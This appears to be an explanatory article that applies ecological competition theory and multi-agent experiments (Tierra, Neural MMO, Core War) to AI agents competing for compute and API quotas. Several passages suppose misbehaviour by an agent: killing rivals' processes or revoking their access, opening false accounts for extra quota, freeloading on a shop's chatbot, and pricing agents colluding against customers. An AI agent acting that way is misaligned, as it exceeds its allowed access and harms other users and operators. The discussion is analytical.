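# Competition among deployed AI agents for scarce resources

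## What do AI agents compete for, and in what ways?

An AI agent is a program built on a learned model that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code, calling online services or trading. For example, a coding agent given a bug report reads and edits the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Each step uses computing power and outside services that other programs also use. Companies run many such agents side by side, and agents from different companies run in the same data centres, trade in the same markets and send messages to the same inboxes.

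AI agents compete for rival resources, meaning that whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. An hour of processor time is rival, and so is the last open seat in a class, but a published recipe is not, because any number of cooks can read it. A rival resource is scarce when the agents together want more of it than is available. A thousand agents that each need a processor are not competing for processors if two thousand are idle.

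AI agents run into scarcity easily because their numbers can grow much faster than the supply of what they need. Anyone with one working agent can start a thousand copies with a command, but the chips and electricity to run them come from factories and power stations. Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on computing power at the RAND Corporation, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the computing power. Software companies are used to growing that fast, unlike their suppliers. Heim says TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and could not keep it about 80 percent busy. Makers of gas turbines, whose market had been flat for a decade, are just as wary of an order for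 many times their usual output.

### Computing capacity

Compute is the processing power, networking and storage that AI models need for training and use, and most of it comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs (Axios, *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*). Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, competes for compute with the firms that buy it through Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. In July 2026, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that compute was so short that the company served Copilot before Azure's customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). An outside firm's agent on Azure can therefore lose compute to Copilot without the two programs ever exchanging a message.

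The shortage had not eased by the autumn. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, described itself in November as "largely sold out through 2027", and Oracle was running its GPUs at 97.9 percent usage and renewing expiring capacity at a 20 percent premium (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, indicated that world production of its chips and systems could fall roughly $100 billion short of what customers need next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*).

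All of these statements come from sellers, who gain if buyers believe that supply is tight. Salesmanship is less likely to explain the price of old hardware. Computing equipment normally loses value as it ages, but Thoelcke reports that prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter.

Epoch AI, a research group rather than a seller, estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) how much text the world's stock of Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run one large open model. These chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the requests, which is measured in tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. For requests of 8,000 tokens, the chips could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second. For requests of 128,000 tokens,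 the figure drops to 500 million, because the model has to process the whole request and then keep it in memory while it writes. Agents tend to send long requests because they include files and a history of earlier steps.

Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so supply was probably enough for ordinary chat but possibly far too small for agents. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. If both rates held, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the traffic goes to small, cheap models, and efficiency gains could let such models do work that now needs large ones.

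### Quotas

When compute runs short, a provider can raise prices or ration. In spring 2026, Heim thought AI companies preferred to ration so that everybody got some service. Providers usually ration with rate limits, which cap how many requests or how much text an account can send in a given time. Most agents reach their models and tools through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An account's allowance on an API is its API quota.

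AI providers tightened usage limits in 2026. In late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models were reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic had begun metering use on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). On April 10, GitHub, the code-hosting site, announced new caps for its coding assistant, citing rapid growth, intensive use and the number of simultaneous sessions, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Agents contributed substantially to the tighter limits. The podcast SuperDataScience reports that Anthropic attributed an earlier set of weekly limits to a small fraction of users who ran Claude in the background around the clock, leaving less capacity for everyone else.

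Agents that share a usage limit compete for it on a small scale. Suppose a company's account can send a model 100,000 tokens a minute. Four customer-service agents use 10,000 each, and a fifth agent, which summarises old documents in the background, uses 40,000. The total is 80,000, so every request goes through.

Now someone gives the fifth agent a bigger archive, which raises its demand to 90,000 and the total to 130,000. In the simplest design, the service keeps one running count for the whole account and resets it each minute. If requests arrive at an even pace, the count reaches the cap after about 46 seconds, and the service refuses everything the account sends for the remaining 14. The count doesn't separate usage by agent, so each customer-service agent loses 23 percent of its requests even though its own demand hasn't changed.

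Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns customers in *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* that all the agents on an account share the same capacity in Bedrock, its service for running models. Without quota management, if one agent exceeds the quota, Bedrock refuses requests from every other agent. AWS recommends tracking each agent's use and giving important agents their own capacity.

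An agent can also gain by demanding more under a shared limit. In the invented account, agents get tokens through in proportion to what they send. If one customer-service agent had more work it could do and doubled its demand to 20,000 tokens, it would get about 14,300 through instead of 7,700, and the other three customer-service agents would drop to about 7,100 each. If all five agents doubled their demand, each would get its old share, but the account would reach its cap after 23 seconds and be blocked for the other 37. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so.

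### Customers and attention

The companies behind AI agents compete for market share, and so do the agents themselves, in the sense that an agent without users soon stops running. A shortage of compute can reduce a company's market share. In spring 2026, Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping pace with demand, and its paying customers met usage limits and outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how AI companies have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, and how a company that buys too little loses customers to its competitors.

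Under GitHub's caps, this can happen within a single working day. A developer who hits the cap must wait or switch to another model, and may not come back if the other model does the job well enough. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, while its customers can leave at any time.

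A shortage of attention is harder to relieve than a shortage of chips. Money can relieve a chip shortage after a year or two of construction, but nobody can build more attention, so money mostly buys a better position among the messages competing for it. For example, a purchasing manager may have half an hour a day for messages from suppliers. When five salespeople write, the manager reads all five messages. When 500 sales agents write, at almost no cost per message, the manager still has only half an hour, and nearly all of the messages go unread, including the one the manager would have wanted.

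### Two ways to harm a rival

Ecologists distinguish two forms of competition for limited resources. In resource competition, a competitor harms its rivals only by using up what they also need. For example, a plant with dense roots strips the soil of nitrogen, and its neighbours wither. In interference competition, a competitor blocks, removes or disables its rivals directly. Some desert ants plug the entrances of a rival species' nests with small stones, which stops the rivals from foraging but doesn't use up any food.

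The document-summarising agent with its big archive is engaged in resource competition. This would become interference if the agent revoked other agents' access to the account or ended their processes to free memory for itself. Aggression, in the narrow sense that is useful for experiments, is interference that benefits the agent only by reducing a rival's access. Ants that carry stones to a rival's nest, for example, get no food from doing so. The definition leaves out motive, which is useful because an observer can check what an act gained but can rarely check what a program intended.

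Ecologists also call resource competition "exploitation competition", where "exploit" just means "use", as a plant exploits the soil. In writing about AI, exploitative behaviour usually means gaining at others' expense by deceit, rule-breaking or over-use. An agent that works steadily through its fair allowance is exploiting a resource only in the ecologist's sense. An agent that opens ten false accounts to get ten allowances is exploitative in the ordinary sense, though it may never interfere with a rival directly. "Resource competition" is therefore the safer name for the ecologists' idea.

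The other term from ecology is the niche, the set of resources and conditions on which a competitor can sustain itself. An agent's niche is the tasks, users or opportunities that keep it in use. In niche displacement, an agent loses some or all of its niche to a competitor and either moves to other work or disappears.

Unlike a species, which starves when it loses its food, an AI system stops when somebody switches it off. OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, in spring 2026, in part to free compute, Tech Brew reports. At the time, the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, had surged to four million a week. Sora and Codex did not compete directly for chips. OpenAI decided that the chips had better uses. Such decisions usually fall to a person or company with a budget, who may keep a losing agent running for years or drop a popular one that costs too much to run.

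### How groups of agents fail

Ecology is less useful for understanding competitors that have goals somebody gave them and could in principle reach an agreement. For these cases, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, provides a useful scheme that sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. For example, two agents of the same company both start heavy jobs at midnight and exhaust their common quota, even though the company would have let either wait an hour. Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, as when two travel agents working for different clients try to book the last seat on a flight. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders, as when two pricing agents that should be competing both keep their prices high and customers pay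 more. A shared schedule would prevent the two jobs from colliding, but it wouldn't help the travellers, because only one can have the seat. Better coordination between the pricing agents would be bad for customers.

Scarcity can play a part in all three, but the foundation does not list it by name among its seven risk factors. The closest is selection pressure, the tendency of competition, repeated deployment and continual learning to favour undesirable behaviour. When the report came out in February 2025, the foundation wrote that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

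Scarcity is at most a precondition for aggression between agents. When there is enough for everyone, an agent gains nothing by blocking a rival, unless its goal is to finish ahead of the others, so aggression should appear only as supplies run down. But scarcity doesn't always lead to aggression. The customer-service agents in the example lost a quarter of their service to an agent that attacked nobody, and they had no means of retaliating even if they had been disposed to. Aggression may depend less on how little there is to share than on whether an agent can reach its rivals, how hard an attack is compared with looking elsewhere, what behaviour training rewarded, and how the supply is divided. Developers and operators can change most of these conditions now, whereas if scarcity alone is to blame, the only real cure is more chips, which are years away.

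## When does one competitor drive another out, and when can both survive?

Competition for resources can eliminate a competitor even if neither side attacks the other. The best-known demonstration uses *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes how the Russian biologist Georgii Gause put five *Paramecium caudatum* into half a cubic centimetre of food medium and counted them every day. Their numbers rose quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off around the fourth day at about 375. Ecologists call this ceiling the carrying capacity, the largest population a place can sustain.

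Gause also grew species in pairs. *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia* but survived with *P. bursaria*, according to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of the experiments. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly bacteria floating in the liquid, whereas *P. bursaria* ate mostly yeast.

*P. aurelia* wasn't the better competitor in every respect. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, which gave it the advantage if the outcome depended on eating the food quickly. *P. aurelia* coped better with the waste products that build up in a crowded tube, so it had the advantage if tolerating them mattered more.

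The general rule, known as the competitive exclusion principle, is that "complete competitors cannot coexist" (Hardin, 1960, *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*). If two populations that don't interbreed live in the same way in the same place, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other. Hardin added that no two species are ever exactly equal, so one always has some edge.

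Hardin illustrates the principle with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, charging each depositor in proportion to their savings. The depositor with the higher rate eventually ends up with all the money, but the principle doesn't predict how long this takes. If the two start with equal savings and interest compounds yearly, the favoured depositor needs about 47,000 years to hold 99 percent of the money.

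The principle is also hard to test. When two similar species keep living together, a believer in the principle can always conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. Hardin accepted this and compared the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also can't test on its own, because no body is free of outside forces. In the laboratory, Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it wasn't always the same one.

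### The Lotka-Volterra equations

In the 1920s and 1930s, the mathematicians Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka worked out equations for two competing populations:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is the rate at which the first one changes. The growth rate r₁ is how fast each individual of the first species multiplies when there is plenty of room. K₁ is the first species' carrying capacity when it lives alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much each member of the second species limits the first species' growth, compared with a member of the first. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of the second species take up as much of the first's capacity as one of its own members. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the first species' effect on the second in the same way.

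Gause explained that the coefficient is zero if the two species use entirely different things and close to 1 if they use the same things in much the same way. It can be far above 1 if one species is wasteful, because each of its members then uses up room for several members of the other.

To find out whether both can survive, suppose the first species has filled its environment (N₁ = K₁) and a few members of the second arrive. The second species can grow only if K₂ − α₂₁K₁ is positive, which means α₂₁ < K₂/K₁. With the roles swapped, the first species can grow only if α₁₂ < K₁/K₂. Each species can recover from low numbers only if its own condition holds, and each condition can hold or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

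| α₁₂ (effect of second on first) | α₂₁ (effect of first on second) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below K₁/K₂ | Below K₂/K₁ | Both survive |
| Below K₁/K₂ | Above K₂/K₁ | The first excludes the second |
| Above K₁/K₂ | Below K₂/K₁ | The second excludes the first |
| Above K₁/K₂ | Above K₂/K₁ | Either can win, depending on starting numbers |

If the carrying capacities are 100 for the first species and 80 for the second, the limits are 100/80 = 1.25 for α₁₂ and 80/100 = 0.8 for α₂₁. If both coefficients are 0.5, both species survive. Their numbers settle where both brackets equal zero, so N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 80, which gives 80 of the first and 40 of the second. If both coefficients rise to 0.9, α₁₂ is still below its limit but α₂₁ is above its own. A full population of 100 of the first species then limits the second as much as 90 of the second's own members would. This exceeds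 the second's carrying capacity of 80, so the second species disappears. At 1.5, both coefficients exceed their limits, and a species that is already well established can keep the other out.

The growth rates don't appear in the table. In the first three rows, they affect only how long the outcome takes, so a competitor that multiplies quickly can still lose.

Multiplying the two survival conditions shows that both species can survive only if α₁₂ times α₂₁ is less than 1. On balance, each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. Gause measured these coefficients in two kinds of yeast that stop growing when the alcohol they excrete becomes too concentrated. With some oxygen in the tubes, the coefficients were 1.25 and 0.85. He also used the alcohol each yeast produced to calculate them independently, and got 1.25 and 0.80. The product of the measured coefficients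 is 1.06, which is too high for stable coexistence, as expected when a single factor limits both species.

Without oxygen, the match was poorer. One yeast slowed the other's growth about three times as much as the other slowed its own, although it produced only about twice as much alcohol. Gause suspected that other waste products also contributed. Because alcohol stopped growth in every tube, these experiments tested how well the equations describe growth in a mixed culture, but not whether one yeast would eventually have vanished.

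### Living on the least

A competition coefficient measures how much one species harms another, but not how. The ecologist David Tilman started instead from the resource the species compete for. His R* rule, as Simha et al. (2022) state it, is that when several species compete for the same resource, the one that can persist at the lowest level of that resource outcompetes the others.

In the simplest version, a population grows at the rate aR − d per individual, where R is the amount of resource left in the environment, a is how well the species turns the resource into growth, and d is its death rate. The population holds steady when R equals d/a, the break-even level called R*. Suppose one alga breaks even at 5 units of phosphate and another at 2. Alone in a lake, the first multiplies until it has drawn the phosphate down to 5. If the second then arrives, it can still grow at that level.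 As it spreads, it draws the phosphate down towards 2, and the first dies out, even if the first grows faster when phosphate is plentiful.

With two resources, both algae may survive if one has the lower R* for phosphate and the other has the lower R* for nitrogen. *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1976) describes a model in which any number of species can live on four resources, so the number of survivors isn't always limited to the number of resources. Earlier proofs of such a limit had all assumed that growth rises in a straight line as resources increase, but real organisms often reach a point at which more food no longer increases growth.

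### How different do competitors have to be?

Competitors can also become less alike. In character displacement, two similar species differ more where they live together than where they live apart. On the larger Galápagos islands, where the small and medium ground finches live side by side, the ornithologist David Lack could easily tell them apart by beak size. On smaller islands with only one of the two, its beak was intermediate in size. Peter and Rosemary Grant later saw such a shift happen. In a year when food was short, many medium ground finches died, and the survivors' beaks differed more, on average, from those of the large ground finch, apparently because the two species had been eating the same large seeds.

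Ecologists grew sceptical of many other examples in the 1970s and 1980s. Differences between neighbouring species can arise by chance, or because the islands where they meet have different food. To establish character displacement, a biologist has to rule out these explanations and show that the differences evolved where the species met.

In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins proposed limiting similarity, the most that species can overlap in resource use and still live together. Ecologists could have used a general limit to work out how many species an environment could hold, but they didn't find one. They could rarely measure overlap directly in the field and often measured body size instead, a poor substitute.

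*Species competition* (Hernández-García, López and colleagues, 2009) showed that whether the Lotka-Volterra equations imply a minimum distance between species depends on how competition weakens as species become less alike. Many people believe the equations always imply one. Species can be arranged along a line by the size of their prey. If competition is strongest between near-identical species and starts falling as soon as they differ, there is no limit to how closely species can be packed. If it stays almost constant over some range and then drops steeply, the species end up at regular gaps of about 1.4 times that range. The bell curve, which ecologists usually assumed, lies exactly on the border between these two cases, so small technical choices in the model can change the result.

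These results assume that the species are equally good competitors. *Species clustering in competitive Lotka-Volterra models*, by Pigolotti, López and Hernández-García, varied their competitive ability by up to 5 percent either way, and gaps appeared even where equal species had packed closely together. When every species competed equally with every other, however far apart they were, any inequality left only one survivor. So how far apart two competitors must be to coexist depends partly on how unequal they are.

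The ecologist Peter Chesson built this dependence into a general theory of coexistence, which compares the stronger competitor's advantage with the overlap between the two niches. For two species in the Lotka-Volterra equations, the overlap, ρ, is the square root of α₁₂ times α₂₁, and the first species' advantage is (K₁/K₂) times the square root of α₂₁/α₁₂. Both survive if the advantage lies between ρ and 1/ρ.

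In the worked example, the coefficients are equal, so the first species' advantage is 100/80, or 1.25. Both species survive at an overlap of 0.5, which allows an advantage of up to 2, but the second dies out at an overlap of 0.9, which allows only 1.11.

Two changes could save the second species. One is to reduce the overlap below 0.8, for instance by giving the second species some food that the first can't eat. Chesson calls changes of this kind stabilising. The other is to reduce the first species' advantage, which Chesson calls equalising. If the second species' carrying capacity rises from 80 to anything above 90, it survives despite an overlap of 0.9. But equalising alone isn't enough when the overlap is complete, because the permitted range then shrinks to nothing and any advantage leads to exclusion.

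The standard field test of coexistence follows the same reasoning as the table. Researchers remove one species, bring back a few individuals, and see whether their numbers increase, then repeat this with the other species. The test takes a lot of work. Siepielski and McPeek reviewed 323 papers on coexistence published between 1972 and 2009 and found only seven that had used it.

### The paradox of the plankton

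The main objection to simple exclusion comes from microscopic algae. Dozens of species drift in the same well-mixed water and need light, carbon dioxide and mostly the same nutrients. These nutrients are so scarce in summer that competition should be fierce. By the exclusion principle, one species ought to take over. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked why this doesn't happen.

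Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions change before any species can win. He compared the time exclusion would take in constant conditions with the time it takes the environment to change significantly. If exclusion is much faster, as with animals in a laboratory, one species drives out the others. If it is much slower, as with birds and mammals that live for years, the effects of the seasons average out and the species best suited to the whole cycle wins. If the two times are about equal, as with algae that reproduce over days or weeks, the advantage keeps passing from one species to another before any can drive out the rest.

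Hutchinson saw a problem with this answer. If species' numbers are always rising and falling, some species should eventually die out by chance, yet fossils in the mud of Linsley Pond in Connecticut show that the same algae had lived there together for centuries or longer. Other things probably help algae coexist. Some need vitamins that others release, predators may hold back a species that would otherwise dominate, and in lakes some species may return each year from the shore. Hutchinson kept the exclusion principle anyway. He thought it was true by logic, so its failure in a real lake was a reason to look for the assumption that didn't hold there.

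Changing conditions don't guarantee coexistence, though. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, Stevenson (2022) simulated two species of forager on a grid of 2,500 cells. They ate the same regrowing food and differed only in how readily they reproduced. In constant conditions, ten fast breeders introduced among 100 slow breeders drove the slow breeders extinct in all ten runs, after 654 generations on average. Extinction took 1,223 generations when the invader was somewhat less fertile.

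When Stevenson alternated summers and winters, both species could survive, but only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates. Slow breeders carried more stored food into the winter, and fast breeders recovered sooner after it. In one version, fast breeders living alone eventually died out because they crowded the grid so heavily in summer that they saved too little food for the winter.

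### Testing the theory on AI agents

The equations can also apply to competitors that aren't alive. Hernández-García and colleagues note that technologies vying for a market compete in this way. But the equations assume that a competitor's numbers rise when it does well and fall when it does badly. This often isn't true of AI agents, because an operator decides how many copies run.

The amount of work an agent does, or the compute it uses, is a better measure of its population than the number of running copies, because one copy may be handling a thousand users while fifty copies of another agent sit idle. Carrying capacity is easier to apply to agents than population is. An account capped at 100,000 tokens a minute has room for ten agents that each use 10,000 tokens a minute, or for two that each use 40,000.

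The same figures give the competition coefficients. A heavy agent takes up the places of four light agents, so the coefficients are 4 and 1/4. Their product is exactly 1, which means the niches overlap completely. The carrying capacities also differ by a factor of exactly four, which puts the pair on the border between the rows of the table. Neither kind of agent has to drive out the other, and any mixture that fits under the cap can last. The quota gives neither kind an advantage, so the outcome depends on something else, usually what the owner thinks each agent is worth.

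In the R* rule, an agent's R* is the smallest supply of compute, or equivalently the highest price, at which its owner still finds it worth running. If compute becomes steadily more expensive, owners should first switch off the agents that earn least per token, and the agent that earns most per token will be the last one running.

This rule doesn't hold when an owner subsidizes an agent. The owner can run it at a loss to win customers, or give it priority, as Microsoft did with Copilot. An agent may therefore survive scarcity only because its owner is rich.

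The equations' account of growth fits AI agents less well. In the equations, new individuals come from existing ones, so a population ten times larger has ten times as many offspring. But the number of new copies of an agent depends on its operator, so the growth rate r describes the operator's budget more than the agent. A trading program fits the equations better if its owner reinvests the profits, which is one reason some researchers treat trading strategies as species.

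Automatic scaling can make a less efficient agent more numerous, whereas inefficiency would shrink a population of algae. Many cloud services add copies of a program when its work piles up. If two agents receive the same number of tasks and one takes twice as long on each, the slower agent's queue grows and the service starts more copies of it.

Shutting down an agent is also less final than the death of an organism. The model's files usually stay in storage, so the agent can return years later exactly as it was. The closest thing in nature is a seed that lies dormant in the soil. A change in price could be enough to bring a displaced agent back. OpenAI, for example, could in principle revive its video generator, Sora, if compute became cheap enough.

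The comparison with character displacement fails because agents don't inherit traits as animals do. Finches' beaks changed because birds with certain beaks survived and passed them on. A developer can read the usage figures, rewrite an agent's instructions and change every copy overnight. The agent can then move into an unoccupied niche without generations of poorly adapted intermediates. But the developer can just as easily copy a rival's most popular feature, so competition could increase the overlap between agents, rather than reduce it as it would between finches. It would take experiments to find out whether agents that learn for themselves drift into separate roles.

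Hutchinson's comparison of how long exclusion takes with how quickly conditions change is the ecological idea that applies best to AI agents. Inside one company, an operator can replace an agent in minutes, long before the tasks or prices change, so one agent can easily drive another out completely. In the wider market, contracts and habits slow customers from switching, and a new version may come out before the weaker product has lost its last user. Many similar products could then survive together for the same reason as the algae, although any of them could be driven out if development stopped.

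An operator could also use the ecologists' field test by giving a new agent a small share of the work alongside an established one, keeping the total quota fixed, and letting each agent's share follow its results. The operator would then swap the roles. If each agent's share grows when it is the newcomer, the two are different enough that both are worth keeping. If only one agent's share grows, the other is probably redundant for that work. The test works only if results determine the shares, because shares set by a manager would reflect the manager's preferences instead.

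## Does repeated competition produce specialists or exploiters?

The ecologists' equations treat each competitor's habits as fixed, so only the population sizes change. AI agents can also change what they do, because some learn from earlier rounds and developers revise the rest. Over many rounds, a losing program may become a specialist, doing work that its rivals do badly. It may also become an exploiter, which uses its rivals' work or disables them. Experiments have produced all of these outcomes, and which one occurred depended in large part on the rules of the contest.

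### Learners that become specialists

Li (2026) argues in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* that competition alone is enough to turn identical learners into specialists. In Li's algorithm, NichePopulation, eight learners make forecasts in an environment that switches between a few conditions, called regimes. In the cryptocurrency version, the regimes are rising, falling, sideways and volatile markets. Every learner has the same five forecasting methods, such as assuming that a trend will continue or that it will reverse.

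At the start of each round, the algorithm picks a regime at random. Each learner favours methods that have worked for it in that regime, but chooses with enough randomness to try unfamiliar ones too. The learner with the highest reward wins, and only the winner learns from the round. It becomes more likely to use the same method in that regime again, and its affinity for the regime rises. Each learner's affinities start out equal and always add up to 1. An optional niche bonus raises a learner's reward by up to 30 percent when the current regime is the one for which it has the highest affinity.

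Li measures specialisation with an index:

SI = 1 − H / log R, where H = −Σ αᵣ log αᵣ

R is the number of regimes, αᵣ is the learner's affinity for regime r, and H is the entropy, which is highest when the affinities are all equal. The index is 0 for a learner with no preference and 1 for a learner with all its affinity in one regime.

Li ran the algorithm on data about cryptocurrency, commodity prices, weather, sunlight, New York taxi traffic and air quality. The index averaged 0.747 with the bonus and 0.329 without it. Learners that chose their methods at random scored 0.127. If a learner has four regimes and equal affinity for three of them, an index of 0.747 means about 92 percent of its affinity is in the fourth, 0.329 means about 70 percent, and 0.127 means about 53 percent.

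The bonus nearly builds the result into the design, because it rewards learners for staying with a regime they have already won in. The runs without it are the better test. There, the affinities only record where a learner has won, so the index shows that each learner's wins were concentrated in certain regimes. This probably starts with luck. A learner that happens to win a few rounds in rising markets gets better at them, while the losers learn nothing and fall behind. Li expects weaker specialisation if several of the best learners could update after each round.

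Li's explanation is that a learner in a crowded regime earns more by moving to an emptier one. But the learners can't move, since all eight compete in every round. Unlike a finch, whose beak handles small seeds badly if it is suited to large ones, a learner also gives up nothing by being good at several regimes, because it keeps separate estimates for each. A single learner could in principle find the best method for all four regimes.

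The index also scores each learner separately, so it would be 1 if all eight specialised in rising markets, even though they would not have divided up the work. In Li's illustration, four learners settle on four different regimes, but its figures are unreliable. For a learner with 82 percent of its affinity in one regime and 6 percent in each of the others, the illustration gives an index of 0.71, but the formula gives 0.52.

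Li also defined the regimes and chose the methods by hand. In the worked example, each reward is a value from a preset table plus random noise, and no method in the table is best in every market. The populations of specialists performed 26.5 percent better than populations whose members all used the single best method. But Li did not test a single program that switched methods with the market, which might have done as well.

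The evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that early luck can lead to lasting differences when only winners learn. Something similar could happen in a company that sends each type of question to whichever agent answered it best last time and then tunes that agent on the results.

### Learners that move apart

In an older experiment, *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), learners could move away from each other. They were small neural networks that had to find food and water in a game world made of tiles. Each agent earned one point for every time step it stayed alive. An eaten food tile had a 2.5 percent chance of growing back at each step, so crowded areas soon ran short of food.

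The agents belonged to between one and eight populations, and the members of each population shared one network. A single population tended to follow one long path into the map. Eight populations spread out along many shorter paths, and each population stayed mostly in its own region, although the reward did not favour being different.

The populations separated only when the map was large and rich in resources. The regions were also clear only when contact between agents was unfavourable. In the combat version, each point of damage moved a point of food and water from the victim to the attacker, so agents had some reason to approach each other, and the regions blurred. The evidence is maps of where the agents went, with no measure of how much the regions overlapped. Occupying a different region is also a much simpler way to specialise than developing a different skill.

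Agents can move away from competitors only if the map has empty regions, so mild scarcity may push them apart while severe scarcity leaves them nowhere to go. For a deployed agent, moving to an empty region might mean using another provider, doing a different kind of work, or running in the middle of the night.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short, self-copying programs competed for processor time and memory. The biologist Thomas Ray, who built it, thought of processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their living space. The memory held about 60,000 instructions, and the first program was 80 instructions long. Tierra ran each program briefly in turn. When the memory was about 80 percent full, it began deleting programs, starting with the oldest but deleting error-prone ones sooner. Random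 copying errors made the programs vary, and Ray gave them no goal.

To reproduce, a program found the markers at its start and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory, and ran its copying routine. Changing a single bit could turn the marker for the copying routine, in the middle of the program, into an end marker. The program would then calculate its length as 45 instructions and produce offspring with no copying routine.

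These offspring couldn't reproduce alone. But Tierra only stopped programs from overwriting each other, not from reading and running each other's code, so a short program could use a neighbour's copying routine. Ray wrote in *parasites* (1996) that such parasites could multiply almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much code to copy.

In the arms race that followed, some hosts resisted the parasites until a new parasite overcame their resistance. Then hyper-parasites appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it permanently lost control of its processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. The parasites died out. The hyper-parasites' descendants became shorter and could reproduce only next to their own kind. This dependence allowed cheaters 27 instructions long to invade by capturing processors as they passed between neighbours.

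The original parasites were exploitative in the everyday sense, but they harmed their hosts only by taking up memory and processor time, which is resource competition rather than interference. The hyper-parasites did interfere with rivals, by taking over their processors. This wasn't aggression in the narrow sense, because the captured processors directly made copies for them.

Exploiters also kept other programs alive. When hosts became rare, parasites could no longer find a copying routine nearby and died off, and the hosts then recovered. In one test, Ray started with 20 sizes of host program, and only eight remained after Tierra had run 30 million instructions. When Ray repeated the test with a parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. A parasite can apparently preserve variety as a predator does among algae, by holding back whichever competitor would otherwise take over.

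Ray didn't design the parasites, but two of Tierra's rules helped them. Programs could run other programs' code, and in the runs with many parasites, each program got an equal share of processor time whatever its length. Equal shares favour short programs, including parasites, which were short because they relied on other programs' code. When Ray made the shares proportional to length, programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually took over.

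An AI agent could be a parasite of this kind without breaking into anything. For example, an agent with no budget for a language model could send its questions to a shop's public chatbot, and the shop would pay for the computing.

### Fighters that become generalists

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which players write programs, called warriors, that share one memory and try to crash each other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write warriors and revise them over many rounds.

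The scoring spread a fixed number of points evenly over the battle and split them among the warriors still running. In a battle between two, each earns one point if both last to the end. If one crashes the other halfway through, the survivor earns 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. Crashing a rival raises the survivor's score only because the rival stops collecting points, so it is aggression in the narrow sense. Because the scoring rewarded attacks, it is unsurprising that warriors attacked, but Kumar and colleagues could find out what kind of attacker would do well.

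The first experiment evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 percent of the human-written ones. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 percent, because it had specialized in one opponent.

Next, each new warrior had to beat the champions of earlier rounds, in 96 separate runs. The new warriors became better at beating human-written warriors they had not faced before. Warriors from different runs also grew more alike in which opponents they could beat, though their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics across many runs. Facing a longer history of champions also cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 percent, compared with facing only the latest champion.

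A single fixed rival produced specialists, while a growing set of rivals produced generalists. But this experiment couldn't have produced a community of specialists. The earlier champions never changed, and each round added only one winner, so two warriors had no chance to adapt to each other and settle into separate roles. The search for each new champion did need variety. Kumar and colleagues kept the best warrior of each behavioural type during the search, and the results got worse when they made all the types compete for one place.

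The results suggest two risks for developers of AI agents. An agent tuned to beat one competitor may do badly against other agents. If every developer instead tunes its agent against the whole market, the agents may behave much alike, even if no developer copies another's code.

### How much aggression can a population sustain?

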